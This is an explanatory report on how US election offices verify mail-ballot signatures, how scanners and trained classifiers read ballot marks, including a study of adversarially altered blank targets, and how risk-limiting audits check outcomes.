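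The rejection rate ranged from 0.04% in Columbia County to 1.5% in Franklin County. After adjusting for age, race, education and income, the auditor estimated that ballots in some counties were four to seven times as likely to be rejected as ballots in others. Ballots in two counties were 18 times as likely to be rejected for mismatched signatures as ballots in another.

To find out whether the decisions were right, the auditor drew a random sample of more than 7,200 signatures from 16 counties. Signature-matching software screened them first. If the software classified a signature as genuine and the county had accepted it, the auditor counted the decision as appropriate. Staff trained by the State Patrol reviewed the rest. When most of these reviewers disagreed with the county, two experienced reviewers from the Secretary of State's office made the final decision.

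From this sample, the auditor estimated that 98.7% of county decisions were appropriate. That is reassuring about accepted ballots, the great majority, but less so about rejected ones. The remaining 1.3% is larger than the rejection rate of 0.72%, so we can't tell from the overall figure alone how many rejections were mistakes. The auditor also reported that the signatures on most rejected ballots were obviously different from those on file, which is more useful for judging rejections.

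Counties with lower rejection rates were more willing to accept inconclusive signatures. They also worked with voters to cure 65% of questioned ballots, compared with 50% elsewhere. Some reviewers said they looked for at least three similarities, while others could not say how many they needed. Experienced reviewers disagreed with one another, and so did members of the audit team.

The audit found large differences between groups of voters. These rates cover both missing and mismatched signatures.

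| Group | Share of ballots rejected |
|---|---:|
| Ages 18–21 | 2.68% |
| Ages 65 and over | 0.17% |
| Black | 2.49% |
| Native American | 1.59% |
| Hispanic | 1.57% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1.24% |
| White | 0.63% |

Washington does not record voters' race, so the auditor estimated it from surnames and addresses. Other characteristics explain part of the differences in rejection rates between groups. After adjusting for them, the auditor estimated that the youngest voters were almost three times as likely as the oldest to have a ballot rejected, and Black voters were twice as likely as white voters. The difference for Native American voters was not statistically significant. Before any adjustment, first-time voters' ballots were rejected at more than five times the rate of experienced voters' ballots.

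The auditor found no evidence that reviewers were biased. The team examined the inconclusive signatures, where bias could most easily have affected decisions, and found no pattern by race or ethnicity. It could not explain the gaps.

Fair reviewers can still produce unequal results if some voters have fewer signatures on file or are harder to reach when a problem comes up. Replacing the reviewers with software would not remove either cause. The sample also misses any forgeries that both the software and the county accepted, because nobody rechecked those signatures.

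### Maricopa County's changing totals

Rejections for mismatched signatures have risen sharply since 2020 in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, mostly under procedures in which people compared the signatures. The figures through 2025 come from Votebeat, including its article *Arizona's Maricopa County reports higher rate of ballot rejections for mismatched signatures*, and the 2026 figure comes from Focal News' *Maricopa County Certifies Election After Record-Setting Count* (2026).

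| November election | Ballots rejected | Per 100,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2020 | 586 | Not reported |
| 2022 | 1,798 | About 140 |
| 2024 | 7,220 | 396 |
| 2025, local | 5,903 | 838 |
| 2026 | 6,089 | Not reported |

Stephen Richer, a Republican who became recorder after the 2020 election, tightened the process, partly in response to criticism from his own party. He added training and gave first reviewers up to three reference signatures instead of one. The county had used software as a first step, but Richer turned it off after some Republicans objected. He wrote in 2022 that he would "much rather machines do the signature review if possible".

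Votebeat found that reviewers had flagged just over 1% of signatures in both 2020 and 2022, which suggests that neither stricter reviewers nor the loss of the software was the main cause of the tripling between those years. The larger change was in the share of problems the county cured after review. In 2020 it cured about 24,000 of 26,000 missing or mismatched signatures, or 92%. In 2022 it cured about 15,500 of 18,500, or 84%. At times in 2020 it had 40 people working on cures, compared with five or six in 2022.

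Richer's successor, Justin Heap, changed the process again after taking office in 2025. Heap says one person used to review a batch of 250 to 500 envelopes, recheck them and send doubtful ones to a supervisor. Now two people from different parties examine each signature together, and doubtful signatures can go through two more levels of review.

In the November 2025 election, the rejection rate was more than double that of 2024. Heap told the county's supervisors that this was "the nature of this type of election". Every registered voter received a ballot by mail, including people who had not voted by mail for years and had only one signature on file. Having few signatures to compare against causes problems everywhere, so this could well explain part of the increase, but the county did not publish the figures needed to separate this effect from that of the new teams.

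The 2026 midterms were a better test because they were an ordinary general election. *Despite smooth midterms, Valley election leaders still can't get along* (Buchanan, 2026) reports that the rejection rate was more than triple that of 2022. Heap replied that the higher rate was a sign his process had worked properly. He also said that no supervisor had come to look at the signatures, and that officials had rejected them "because they don't match".

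Most of the increase since 2022 had already happened by 2024, when Richer was still in office, so comparing 2026 only with 2022 probably overstates the importance of Heap's changes. The county rejected fewer ballots in 2026 than in 2024, but 2024 was a presidential election, when turnout is higher. If the number of mail ballots was about the same as in 2022, the 2026 rejection rate was roughly 475 per 100,000, or about a fifth higher than in 2024.

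Heap may be right that the rejected signatures look different from those on file. Reporters who examined hundreds of the signatures rejected in 2022 also found that many did. But the check is meant to establish who signed, and people's signatures vary. Nate Kennedy, whose ballot the county rejected that year, said he signs his name in two ways depending on the document. A rising rejection rate is therefore not evidence of more accurate review or proof of more mistakes. Contacting a random sample of voters whose envelopes were accepted or rejected would help settle the question.

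### Curing a questioned signature

Letting voters confirm a questioned signature, known as curing the ballot, can matter as much as the signature comparison itself, as it did in Maricopa County in 2022. Arizona counties must notify the voter, who can confirm the signature by phone, by text or in person until five days after a federal election or three days after a local one. Washington allows three weeks after a general election. The Stanford-MIT Healthy Elections Project found that in 2020, Texas, Tennessee, Mississippi, Arkansas and South Dakota rejected ballots with mismatched signatures without giving voters a chance to cure them.

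Five days is often too short to reach a voter by mail. When Votebeat and its partner wrote to the 1,798 Maricopa County voters, only about half the letters arrived within that time. The county also has little time to find problems with ballots returned late, and in 2022 voters dropped off 290,000 mail ballots on Election Day. If the county flags a signature less than a week before the election, it calls the voter instead of writing, provided it has a phone number. It planned to add text messages in 2024.

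That year, voting rights groups asked for more time, arguing that administrative problems had left 350,000 voters unable to fix their signatures by the deadline. JURIST's *Arizona Supreme Court denies petition to extend deadline to fix mail-in ballots* (2024) reports that the court refused on the last day of the cure period. The county had flagged only about 1% of signatures in earlier elections, so most of those voters probably had nothing to fix, but they could not have known that beforehand.

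Some voters never hear that their ballots were rejected. Nicala Schmit voted for the first time in 2022 and learned from the reporters' letter that the county had rejected her ballot. County records showed that it had also rejected her ballots in 2023 and 2024. Such a voter can keep having ballots rejected, because a rejected envelope does not give the office a better signature to compare against in the next election.

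In November 2025, election workers misplaced 2,288 ballots and found them about eight hours before the cure deadline. Staff then contacted voters with questionable signatures every three hours, and all but 16 of the ballots counted. The uncounted ballots amount to about 700 per 100,000, only slightly below the county's overall rate. Nobody reported how many signatures staff had questioned, so it is hard to say how much the extra calls achieved.

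Political parties also contact voters to get them to cure their ballots, which gives some voters more help than others. In Arizona's 2022 race for attorney general, the group organizing the Democratic effort said it had persuaded 3,400 people to cure their ballots. The Democrat, Kris Mayes, won by 280 votes. Voters without a party made up 31% of the state's registered voters but about 40% of those whose ballots Maricopa County rejected over mismatched signatures, perhaps partly because newly registered voters are less likely to belong to a party. A state law now requires counties to give the parties a daily list of voters who need to fix a problem, which will mostly help the voters a party wants to reach.

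### Confirming identity without matching signatures

In November 2026, Arizona let voters who dropped off a mail ballot on Election Day show identification instead of having their signatures checked. More than 75,000 did so, about a quarter of those who dropped off a ballot that day, according to *Did a new voting option help speed up election results in Arizona?* (Hupka, 2026). Officials disagreed about whether this option had sped up the count.

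Besides saving time, 75,000 fewer checks would spare 375 voters a false flag if staff wrongly question 0.5% of the signatures they check. These voters would have been among the hardest to reach in time, since their ballots arrived on the last day. But the option does not help people who vote by mail because they cannot easily travel.

Other states, including Georgia and Texas, ask mail voters for an identification number. Software can compare numbers by a fixed rule, without the judgment that comparing handwriting requires. Supporters of using numbers in Arizona argue that it would save valid ballots that reviewers now reject. Opponents expect more rejections, because voters can leave the number out or write the wrong one. Votebeat cites an MIT analysis finding that states requiring both a signature and identification generally reject more ballots, but little research directly compares the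 two methods. Arizona voters narrowly rejected an identification-number proposal in 2022.

Ten states check only that the envelope has a signature. This avoids false mismatches but removes one check on who signed. *Physical Cryptographic Signatures for Absentee Ballots* (2018) proposes that voters use a secret shared with the election office to work out a code and write it on the envelope. A forger without the secret could not produce the code, however well they imitated the voter's handwriting. According to the paper, however, people may not accept copying out long numbers.

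Better forms can prevent missing signatures, a separate problem that accounted for another 1,299 rejected ballots in Maricopa County in 2022. Pima County, Arizona, redesigned its envelope with red warnings and a large "Wait!". Officials in Benton County, Washington, noticed fewer unsigned ballots after they began printing voters' names on the envelope.

### Faulty petition software in Arizona

Lawyers in Arizona have used similar software to challenge the signatures that candidates collect to get on the ballot. No official checks these petitions at first, so the state relies on private lawsuits to find invalid signatures. Besides comparing handwriting, challengers look for missing addresses and dates, and for signers who are not registered in the district or belong to the wrong party.

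In 2024, lawyers at the firm Snell and Wilmer introduced Veracity Petitions, a software product. Opposing lawyers found that most of the signatures it had flagged in several cases were valid, and the plaintiffs dropped four lawsuits that relied on it. In one case, 77 of 103 challenges were baseless. In another, a county review found that 449 of 820 challenged signatures were valid, according to the Arizona Capitol Times' *Automated petition review*. Across these two cases, 57% of the flags were false. The company still offers the software and says that lawyers and reviewers validate its results before it issues a final report.

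A competing product, Signafide, uses machine learning, and at least two people check its findings before it flags a signature. Its co-founder Kory Langhofer, who has a commercial interest in the technology, describes the software in Arizona Agenda's *a ballot measure killing machine* as "on its best day, an assist for humans".

The incorrect flags in Arizona were discovered because each lawsuit had an opponent with a strong reason to check every line and a county with the records to settle the dispute. A voter whose envelope is in doubt usually has neither a lawyer nor access to the signatures on file. Voters would have the same disadvantages if someone ran their old envelopes through software after an election, as the FBI has shown interest in doing with signatures from 2020.

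## Reading marks on paper ballots

After staff accept Dana Reed's envelope and take out the ballot, a scanner reads the marks on it to record her votes. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports that scanners read hand-marked ballots in about two-thirds of the United States. An error at this step is harder to correct than a questioned signature, because nobody can trace the ballot back to Reed and ask what she meant.

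### From paper to votes

Some scanners read a ballot one row at a time, without making an image of the whole ballot. They use black rectangles along the edge of the page to find each row, and a light sensor measures the light reflected by the voting target in each column. A filled target reflects less light than an empty one, so the scanner uses a threshold on the sensor reading to tell them apart.

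Other scanners capture the full page. At 200 dots per inch, a letter-size ballot becomes an image of 1,700 by 2,200 pixels. The paper speeds up and slows down as it passes through the machine, so software first corrects the stretching this causes. It then lines up fixed features on the page with those on a reference ballot and adjusts the colors for that model of scanner. The reference ballot shows where every target is, so the software can crop each one into a small image.

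The software then uses these small pictures to interpret the marks. If the alignment was off, a picture may show the space beside the target, or a neighboring candidate's target.

The contest rules apply only after that. In a contest for one seat, one marked target is a vote, none is an undervote, and two or more are an overvote, which normally counts for nobody. The scanner saves the result as a cast vote record, an electronic list of the choices on that ballot.

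What happens to a problem ballot depends largely on whether the voter is present when it is scanned. *VotingWorks VxSuite 4.0 Voting System Test Report* (Bickley, 2026) describes the process in a system from VotingWorks, a nonprofit manufacturer. If the election office has turned on warnings for overvotes, the polling-place scanner holds the ballot and alerts the voter, who can cast it anyway or take it back and correct it. The central scanner, which offices often use for mail ballots, pauses and displays the ballot for staff, who can count it as it is or set it aside. Because Reed voted by mail, she does not get the chance to correct a mistake.

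### Darkness thresholds and trained classifiers

According to VotingWorks' *Reliably Detectable Marks*, the company's software uses a fixed rule that measures the share of the target area that is dark and counts a vote if that share exceeds a threshold, 7% by default. A filled target, a half-filled one or an X counts, but a light dot, a fold through the target or a short line across its corner does not.

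Like other fixed rules, this one is easy to check. But it measures only how much of the target is dark, so a small, deliberate tick and a smudge of the same size get the same result.

A trained classifier could do better, because it can learn what a tick looks like. Mahmood and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Barretto and others in which convolutional neural networks, which recognize images by combining small local patterns, outperformed simpler classifiers. The networks reached 99.9% accuracy on ballots that people had labeled. If that means one error per 1,000 targets, the software would misread 5,000 of the five million targets in an election with 100,000 ballots and 50 targets on each. The real number could be much lower, since most targets are plainly blank or filled.

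### Marginal marks and voter intent

The difficult cases are marginal marks, which fall close to the boundary between marked and blank. They include checkmarks, crosses, light shading and accidental marks.

Federal standards set some limits on how scanners treat marks on paper ballots. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC) certifies voting systems against voluntary guidelines, which many states use in their own approvals. *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines Version 2.0* (2021) requires a system to detect a dark pencil line one millimeter thick that runs through the center of the target along its full length. The system must not treat marginal marks differently based on factors such as which candidate they are beside. It also must not read a mark as a vote on one pass and as blank on the next. But it may switch between either of those readings and "marginal", because no scanner can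 classify a mark exactly on the threshold the same way every time.

An office can use two thresholds instead of one, so that people examine the marks in between. The example below uses invented measurements.

| What is in the target | Dark area | One threshold at 7% | Vote above 12%, review from 4% to 12% |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Filled oval | 70% | Vote | Vote |
| X | 16% | Vote | Vote |
| Small tick | 9% | Vote | Staff review |
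| Faint pencil line | 5% | Blank | Staff review |
| Speck of dirt | 1% | Blank | Blank |

The two-threshold setting gives staff a chance to count a faint pencil line, but they have more ballots to review. VotingWorks offers the setting as an option. Unless an office turns it on, the system classifies every mark as valid or invalid, with no ambiguous category.

The scanner measures the target, while staff who adjudicate a ballot try to work out what the voter intended, under guidelines that vary by state. Suppose a voter fills in one candidate's oval, crosses it out and fills in another's. Both ovals are dark, so the software finds an overvote. A person can see that the voter changed their mind and, where state rules allow, count the vote for the second candidate.

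During adjudication, staff can correct a misread vote only if the ballot is sent to them for review. If a voter circles a candidate's name and leaves the oval empty, the software records an undervote. Voters often skip contests, so the undervote looks normal and staff may never see the ballot. An office that reviews overvotes but not undervotes will therefore correct some kinds of misread vote and miss others.

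A better remedy for in-person voters is to set polling-place scanners to reject ballots with marginal marks, so that voters can fix the marks themselves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, recommended this in comments on an earlier draft standard.

### Handwritten names

A scanner can count the write-in votes in a contest, but the count does not show who received them. Under the EAC's guidelines, someone must adjudicate each handwritten name, using an image or the ballot itself. Even names that voters type on a ballot-marking device need this check.

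State rules determine whether a write-in candidate must register in advance, which misspellings are acceptable, and what to do when a voter writes in someone whose name is printed on the ballot. The system must also let officials treat two spellings as one person, and handle a voter who uses a write-in to vote for the same candidate twice in a contest for several seats.

In the VotingWorks system, this work happens on a separate workstation after voting. The polling-place scanner prints its totals when the polls close, without the results of this work, so those totals can differ from the final count even when nothing is wrong. Handwriting recognition could help staff by grouping similar names, but a program that made the decisions itself would have to handle variant spellings, which produced many doubtful flags in West Bengal.

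### How accurate classifiers are on ordinary ballots

Mahmood and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Connecticut, tested whether trained classifiers would be safe to use for interpreting marks. They built four sets of labeled images. The plain set had 42,679 grayscale images of targets, 35,429 blank and 7,250 filled, with no marginal marks. The combined set added 423,703 artificial marks close to the boundary, for a total of 466,382 images. The other two sets were color versions of these.

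The researchers trained six models, ranging from a simple linear classifier with about 2,000 parameters to image models with about 57 million. The table gives each grayscale model's accuracy on images held back from training.

| Model | Trained on plain set, tested on plain | Trained on plain set, tested on combined | Trained on combined set, tested on plain | Trained on combined set, tested on combined |
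|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Support vector machine (linear) | 100% | 78.9% | 91.7% | 59.5% |
| SimpleCNN | 99.99% | 77.8% | 100% | 91.7% |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 78.6% | 99.99% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-20 | 99.98% | 78.6% | 99.99% | 90.9% |
| Twins | 100% | 78.5% | 100% | 93.6% |
| CaiT | 100% | 78.6% | 99.95% | 92.0% |

Nearly every model classified clearly blank or filled targets almost perfectly. Marginal marks were much harder, and only the models trained on them scored above 90% on the combined set. The linear model was too simple to benefit from the extra training.

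About nine in ten images in the combined set are artificial boundary cases, so the lower figures don't predict accuracy on real ballots. The labels also came from an optical scanner rather than from people, so "accurate" means that a model agreed with the scanner, which may have misjudged what a voter would have meant by such a mark.

### Blank targets that a classifier reads as votes

The researchers then considered what could happen if somebody compromised the company that prints a county's ballots. They think an outside attack on the company is more likely than sabotage by its staff. The attacker would alter some blank targets too slightly for voters or officials to notice, but the classifier would read them as marked.

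They first tested altered images directly on a computer, then printed and scanned them. They judged that people could not see changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 on a screen, or up to 16 on paper. The table shows how often models trained on the combined set misread blank targets at those limits. Each figure is based on 500 targets.

| Model | Printed, not altered | Altered by up to 8 levels, digital | Altered by up to 16 levels, printed |
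|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Support vector machine | 15.2% | 100% | 100% |
| SimpleCNN | 0% | 55.0% | 0% |
| VGG-16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20 | 0.6% | 100% | 3.8% |
| Twins | 0% | 100% | 15.6% |
| CaiT | 0% | 0% | 86.4% |

In the digital test, three of the six models misread every altered target and two misread none. When the researchers raised the limit to 16 levels, all six models misread every altered target.

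Printing removed much of the alterations' effect. Laser printers imitate gray with patterns of black dots, which blurred the alterations. SimpleCNN and VGG-16 made no errors on the printed targets, and ResNet-20 made few. CaiT did worse in print than in the digital test because the printed alterations were larger. When alterations were limited to 8 levels, it misread only 2.6% of printed targets.

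The support vector machine failed completely, but it also misread 15% of unaltered printed targets, so it would be too inaccurate to use in an election anyway. CaiT's result is more worrying because an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the weakness. The model made no errors on 500 ordinary printed blanks but misread 86% of the altered ones.

Security tests can also be misleading. Standard attacks often failed against the three convolutional models (SimpleCNN, VGG-16 and ResNet-20) because of rounding in the computer's arithmetic, which made some of them look far safer than they were. A laboratory that ran only these attacks could easily approve a vulnerable model.

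### Why training on marginal marks can backfire

Blank and filled targets look very different, so a classifier trained only on these can put its boundary almost anywhere between them. A small change to a blank target is then unlikely to make the classifier read it as marked. Training on faint marks tends to move the boundary closer to blank, so a smaller change is enough to cause that error.

ResNet-20, for example, correctly classified every altered digital image at 8 levels after training on the plain set, but misclassified every image at only 4 levels after training on the combined set. VGG-16 was the exception, as its accuracy at 8 levels rose from 14% with the plain set to 100% with the combined set. In print, the attacks were ineffective against all the models trained only on the plain set.

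However, an election office could not solve the problem by leaving marginal marks out of the training data, because real voters make them. A classifier trained without those marks would be less vulnerable to altered ballots but would misread unaltered ballots more often.

### How a small error rate could change a result

Suppose 100,000 people vote and 10,000 of them leave one contest blank. If the scanner reads 5% of those blanks as votes for the trailing candidate, it adds 500 votes, which would be enough to reverse a result of 45,200 to 44,800.

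The false mark also affects people who voted in the contest. If they chose the favored candidate, the scanner still reads one vote for that candidate. But 5% of the opponent's 45,200 voters, or 2,260 people, now have ballots that appear to contain an overvote. Mahmood and colleagues assume in their own example that 30% of such voters cast the ballot anyway. At that rate, the opponent loses 678 votes, more than the 500 the favored candidate gained from blanks.

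In the researchers' example, 12% of voters skip the contest and the classifier misreads 10% of altered targets. The candidate who was two points behind finishes about half a point ahead.

The attack is therefore most dangerous in close contests that many people skip. In the 2020 state legislative elections in Arizona, Nevada, Georgia, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, 21 of 776 races had margins under 2%. In the four states with data on blank votes, 4.7% to 11.7% of voters skipped their legislative race. The researchers consider a presidential race an unlikely target because almost everyone votes in it.

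An attack on this scale would leave signs. In the 100,000-ballot example, if everyone voted in person, more than 2,000 voters would get a scanner warning that they had chosen two candidates when they could see only one mark. About 80 would get the same warning on a replacement ballot. The paper would also still look blank to a person where the scanner detected the extra mark, so a hand check would read the ballot correctly.

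Offices could look for the problem before voting starts by scanning unmarked ballots from each print run. If every ballot has one altered blank and the scanner misreads 5% of altered blanks as votes, a test of 100 ballots has a 99% chance of finding at least one false vote. If only one ballot in ten has an altered blank, the chance falls to 39%, and the office would need to scan about 1,000 ballots for a 99% chance.

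### What the study leaves open

Mahmood and colleagues trained all six models themselves, choosing them to cover a range of designs, not to imitate any manufacturer's software. Their results show that some accurate classifiers are easy to fool. Because they tested no vendor's product, the results don't show whether any scanner in use has this weakness.

The printed tests also used one office printer and one scanner, with targets on test sheets rather than complete ballots. Commercial presses add less visual noise than laser printers, so alterations might survive better on real ballots. But the researchers judged by eye which alterations people would miss, and did not test this with voters or election workers, some of whom might notice a faintly gray oval.

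They recommend that vendors disclose how their scanners interpret marks and that states write voter-intent rules precise enough for researchers to label marginal marks consistently. They also suggest building software that classifies marks more as people do, and having scanners privately alert voters to marginal marks. The alert would be useful even on scanners that don't use machine learning, because only the voter knows what an ambiguous mark means.

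### What certified systems disclose

Three manufacturers now have a system certified to version 2.0 of the guidelines, though none did when Mahmood and colleagues wrote their paper. The dates below come from the EAC's *Certified Voting Systems* (2026), a later EAC notice for Verity Vanguard 1.1, and an announcement by VotingWorks (2026).

| System | Manufacturer | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Verity Vanguard 1.0 | Hart InterCivic | Certified July 7, 2025 |
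| VSR1 2.1 | Smartmatic | Certified November 26, 2025 |
| Verity Vanguard 1.1 | Hart InterCivic | Certified June 26, 2026 |
| VxSuite 4.0 | VotingWorks | Announced September 28, 2026 |

These systems are still new to American elections. Hart InterCivic's *Virginia and Hart Celebrate a New VVSG 2.0 Chapter with Verity Vanguard®* lists six Virginia jurisdictions that were to use Vanguard for the first time in November 2026. Most entries on the EAC's list of certified systems met a 2005 standard. New systems from ES&S, Liberty Vote (formerly Dominion) and Unisyn are still going through certification, according to the EAC's *Voting Systems Under Test* (2026).

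On disclosure about marks, Version 2.0 requires only that a system can produce a report of its detection thresholds, so that the information is available on request. The accompanying discussion adds that manufacturers must not keep their specifications proprietary, because auditors need to understand what counts as a valid mark. Mahmood and colleagues overstate the requirement when they describe it as making vendors publish how their systems classify a target, though a 2020 draft did require published specifications.

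Knowing the threshold gives an auditor most of what they need to understand a darkness rule, but very little of what they need to understand a trained classifier, because the classifier's score depends on thousands or millions of learned numbers. The auditor would also need the model itself, and probably the images and labels that the manufacturer used to train it.

Disclosure can also help attackers, who can fool a classifier more easily if they know exactly how it works. But secrecy would leave election offices unable to explain why a mark counted. NIST warned in its comments on the earlier draft that a system counts votes with a "mystery algorithm" if its maker cannot specify which marks it reliably detects. A fixed darkness rule largely avoids this trade-off because a printer could create a false vote only by darkening a good part of the target, which people are more likely to notice.

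VotingWorks discloses more than the guidelines require. It publishes its rule and default threshold, and an official can check the setting on any of its scanners in a readiness report. Levine (2025) reported in *Can publicly viewable software code help restore faith in voting machines?* that the company was also the first to seek federal certification for a system with publicly viewable code.

The EAC's list of certified systems gives each system's name, manufacturer, standard and date, but not how it interprets marks. The guidelines' requirements for marks describe what a scanner must detect and do not rule out machine learning, so an office cannot learn from certification alone whether its scanner uses a trained classifier. The EAC could require manufacturers to disclose this in version 2.1 of the guidelines, which it had not approved as of October 2026, according to ES&S's *Voluntary Voting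 System Guidelines (VVSG) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Without such a requirement, an office has to ask the manufacturer, preferably before signing a contract.

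## Audits that check the count without trusting the software

An election office can check whether its scanner's count gave the right winner without understanding the scanner's software. People can read some of the paper ballots and compare what they find with the machine count. This works whether the scanner uses a fixed darkness rule or a trained classifier, and whether a wrong count came from a bug, a bad setting or an attack.

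### Software independence

Computer scientists call a voting system software-independent if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. In *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, Rivest (2008) argued that nobody can realistically prove a large program free of errors, so officials should "verify the election results, not the voting system".

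Touchscreen machines that store votes only in memory are not software-independent, because the software's records are the only evidence of how people voted. Louisiana is the only state that still uses them, according to MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*. Optical scanners are software-independent because people can recount the paper ballots and correct the outcome without holding the election again. Version 2.0 of the federal voting system guidelines requires software independence.

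A system can be software-independent even if nobody ever opens the ballot boxes. *A Declaration of Software Independence* (Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes a system that people can verify from an election that they have verified. It also points out that the original definition, read literally, would accept a system that raised an alarm after every election, even when the outcome was right.

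### Whether the paper can be trusted

A hand-marked ballot shows what the voter did, but a ballot-marking device prints the ballot from choices the voter makes on a touchscreen. The printed ballot shows those choices only if the software printed them correctly, and only the voter can check whether it did.

Few voters check their printed ballots carefully. *Evidence-Based Elections* (Appel and Stark, 2020) cites a study of Tennessee voters in 2018 in which 47% did not look at the printed ballot at all. The others looked at a ballot with 18 contests for an average of 3.9 seconds. In a separate experiment, researchers had the voting machine change one vote on every printed ballot, and only 7% of participants noticed.

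Suppose a hacked device changes the vote on 5% of ballots and 7% of voters catch such errors. About one voter in 285 complains and gets a new ballot, while 4.65% of ballots keep the changed vote. The voters who complain cannot prove that the machine made the mistake.

Rivest still counted these devices as software-independent because he assumed enough voters would notice a problem. Appel and Stark reply that an error is effectively undetectable if the only people who notice it cannot prove it. The 7% figure supports them, though it comes from an experiment rather than a real election.

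Paper ballots also have to survive intact until the audit. Appel and Stark recommend a compliance audit first, in which staff check that the number of sheets sent to each polling place equals the total cast, spoiled and left blank. Staff also compare the number of ballots with the number of signatures in the poll book, and check seal numbers, custody logs and video of the storage room. They need a ballot manifest, which lists how many ballots each box holds, and should not copy it from the scanner. If someone scanned one box twice and missed another, a copied manifest would repeat the mistake.

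Georgia's full hand count in 2020 was good evidence that the machines had correctly counted what was on the paper. It was much weaker evidence that the paper matched what voters had chosen, because most in-person voters had used ballot-marking devices. Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, said the hand count had proved the accuracy of the machine count, but Stark (2024) objected that an audit cannot make an untrustworthy vote record trustworthy.

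### A ballot-polling audit, step by step

A risk-limiting audit examines randomly drawn ballots until there is strong evidence that the reported winner won, or until people have counted every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. At a limit of 5%, if the reported winner lost, the audit has at least a 95% chance of correcting the outcome. MIT Election Lab notes that people often misread the limit as the chance that the announced result is wrong.

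In a ballot-polling audit, people read each sampled ballot without looking at how the machine recorded it. Lindeman, Stark and Yates, in *BRAVO*, published the best-known method in 2012. For a race between two candidates, let *s* be the reported winner's share of their combined vote. The auditors then follow a fixed procedure:

- Start a running product at 1.
- Multiply it by 2*s* for each sampled ballot that has a vote for the reported winner.
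- Multiply it by 2(1 − *s*) for each one that has a vote for the reported loser.
- Leave it unchanged for a ballot with no valid vote for either.
- Stop when the product reaches 1 divided by the risk limit.

If *s* is 55%, each vote for the winner multiplies the product by 1.10 and each vote for the loser multiplies it by 0.90. With a 5% risk limit, the audit stops when the product reaches 20. If the first five ballots are winner, winner, loser, winner, loser, the product starts at 1 and becomes 1.10, 1.21, 1.09, 1.20 and 1.08. The product grows slowly because votes for the loser cancel most of the gain from votes for the winner.

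The procedure limits the risk because it works like a bet that the reported winner really won. If the race was actually a tie, each ballot is equally likely to multiply the product by 1.10 or 0.90, an average of exactly 1, so the bet is fair. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets, without borrowing, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the reported winner actually lost, the odds are even worse. *ALPHA* (Stark, 2022) proves this, and the proof holds however many times the auditors check the product.

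If the reported share is right, the audit should need about 608 ballots. On a logarithmic scale, each ballot adds an average of:

0.55 × ln(1.10) + 0.45 × ln(0.90) = 0.00501

The target is ln(20), or 2.996. The last ballot usually takes the logarithm of the product past the target by about half of ln(1.10), or 0.048, which brings the total to 3.044. Dividing that by 0.00501 gives a sample of 608 ballots. If 335 of them are for the winner and 273 for the loser, the product is 23.7 and the audit stops. If one of the winner's votes had gone to the loser instead, the product would be 19.4 and the audit would continue.

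The 608 is an average and includes only ballots with a vote for one of the two candidates. If one voter in ten skipped the contest, staff would have to pull about 676 ballots. Appel and Stark estimate that finding a ballot and writing down its votes takes about two minutes, so 676 ballots would take roughly 23 hours of work.

This method works poorly when the machine reports the right winner but overstates the margin. Suppose the machine reports 55% for the winner, but the true share is 52%. Each ballot then lowers the logarithm of the product slightly on average, and in a large election the audit has nearly an even chance of ending in a full hand count that only confirms the winner. Stark's ALPHA method avoids much of this unnecessary counting by revising its estimate of the winner's share as auditors read more ballots. ALPHA is a statistical formula that anyone with the sample can recalculate,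 not a trained model, although its full name includes the word "learns".

### Why comparison audits need fewer ballots

A ballot-level comparison audit checks the scanner's cast vote records against the paper ballots. Staff draw a record at random, find the matching ballot and check whether a person reads it the same way the scanner did.

Each ballot checked in a comparison audit gives much stronger evidence than one checked in a polling audit. If the reported result is right, a polling audit still draws a vote for the loser 45% of the time, but a comparison audit should almost never find a mismatch. In Minnesota's 2008 Senate race, the scanners' totals matched the hand recount with 99.99% accuracy, according to Appel and Stark.

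A wrong outcome requires many mismatches between the ballots and their records. If the reported margin is 10% of the ballots, at least 5% of the records must be wrong for the reported winner to have lost, because one misread ballot can change the margin by at most two votes. In that case, the chance that 59 random ballots would all match their records is below 5%.

Appel and Stark describe a method that requires slightly more ballots, about 7 divided by the margin, where the margin is a share of all ballots in the pool. The table compares this method with ballot polling at a 5% risk limit, assuming the reported results are correct and every ballot has a vote for one of two candidates.

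| Margin | Expected ballots, polling | Expected ballots, comparison |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20% | 154 | 35 |
| 10% | 608 | 70 |
| 4% | 3,769 | 175 |
| 1% | About 60,000 | 700 |

Halving the margin doubles the number of ballots a comparison audit must check but roughly quadruples the number for a polling audit. The size of the electorate hardly affects either number. In California's 2018 primary for governor, with about 7 million ballots, Appel and Stark calculate that a comparison audit of the race for second place would have needed to check about 80 ballots statewide, and a polling audit 443.

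Comparison audits need equipment that links each record to its sheet of paper, for example by printing a number on the ballot after it has left its envelope. Many older systems cannot do this. An office can instead have people count whole batches of ballots and compare their counts with the machine's subtotals, but this takes far more work. VotingWorks estimates that people would have to count about 25,600 ballots for a 4% margin among a million ballots. Georgia's 2022 batch audit covered more than 231,000 ballot cards, and Stark (2023) estimates that a newer method would have needed about 1,300.

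An inaccurate ballot manifest can also make an audit exceed its risk limit. To address this, *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) proposes a statistical test of the manifest and an audit in which staff pick a ballot from a batch before looking up its record.

Whichever method an office uses, it has to publish the machine results before anyone draws the sample. Otherwise, someone who controlled the software could make sure the sampled records were correct. To keep the sample unpredictable, officials in several states roll dice in public and use the numbers to start the random selection.

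### What the audit cannot show

An audit can show that the machine count produced the wrong winner without showing why. Mahmood and colleagues note that tracing the cause can be difficult or impossible. An unidentified fault may also have affected unaudited contests on the same ballot.

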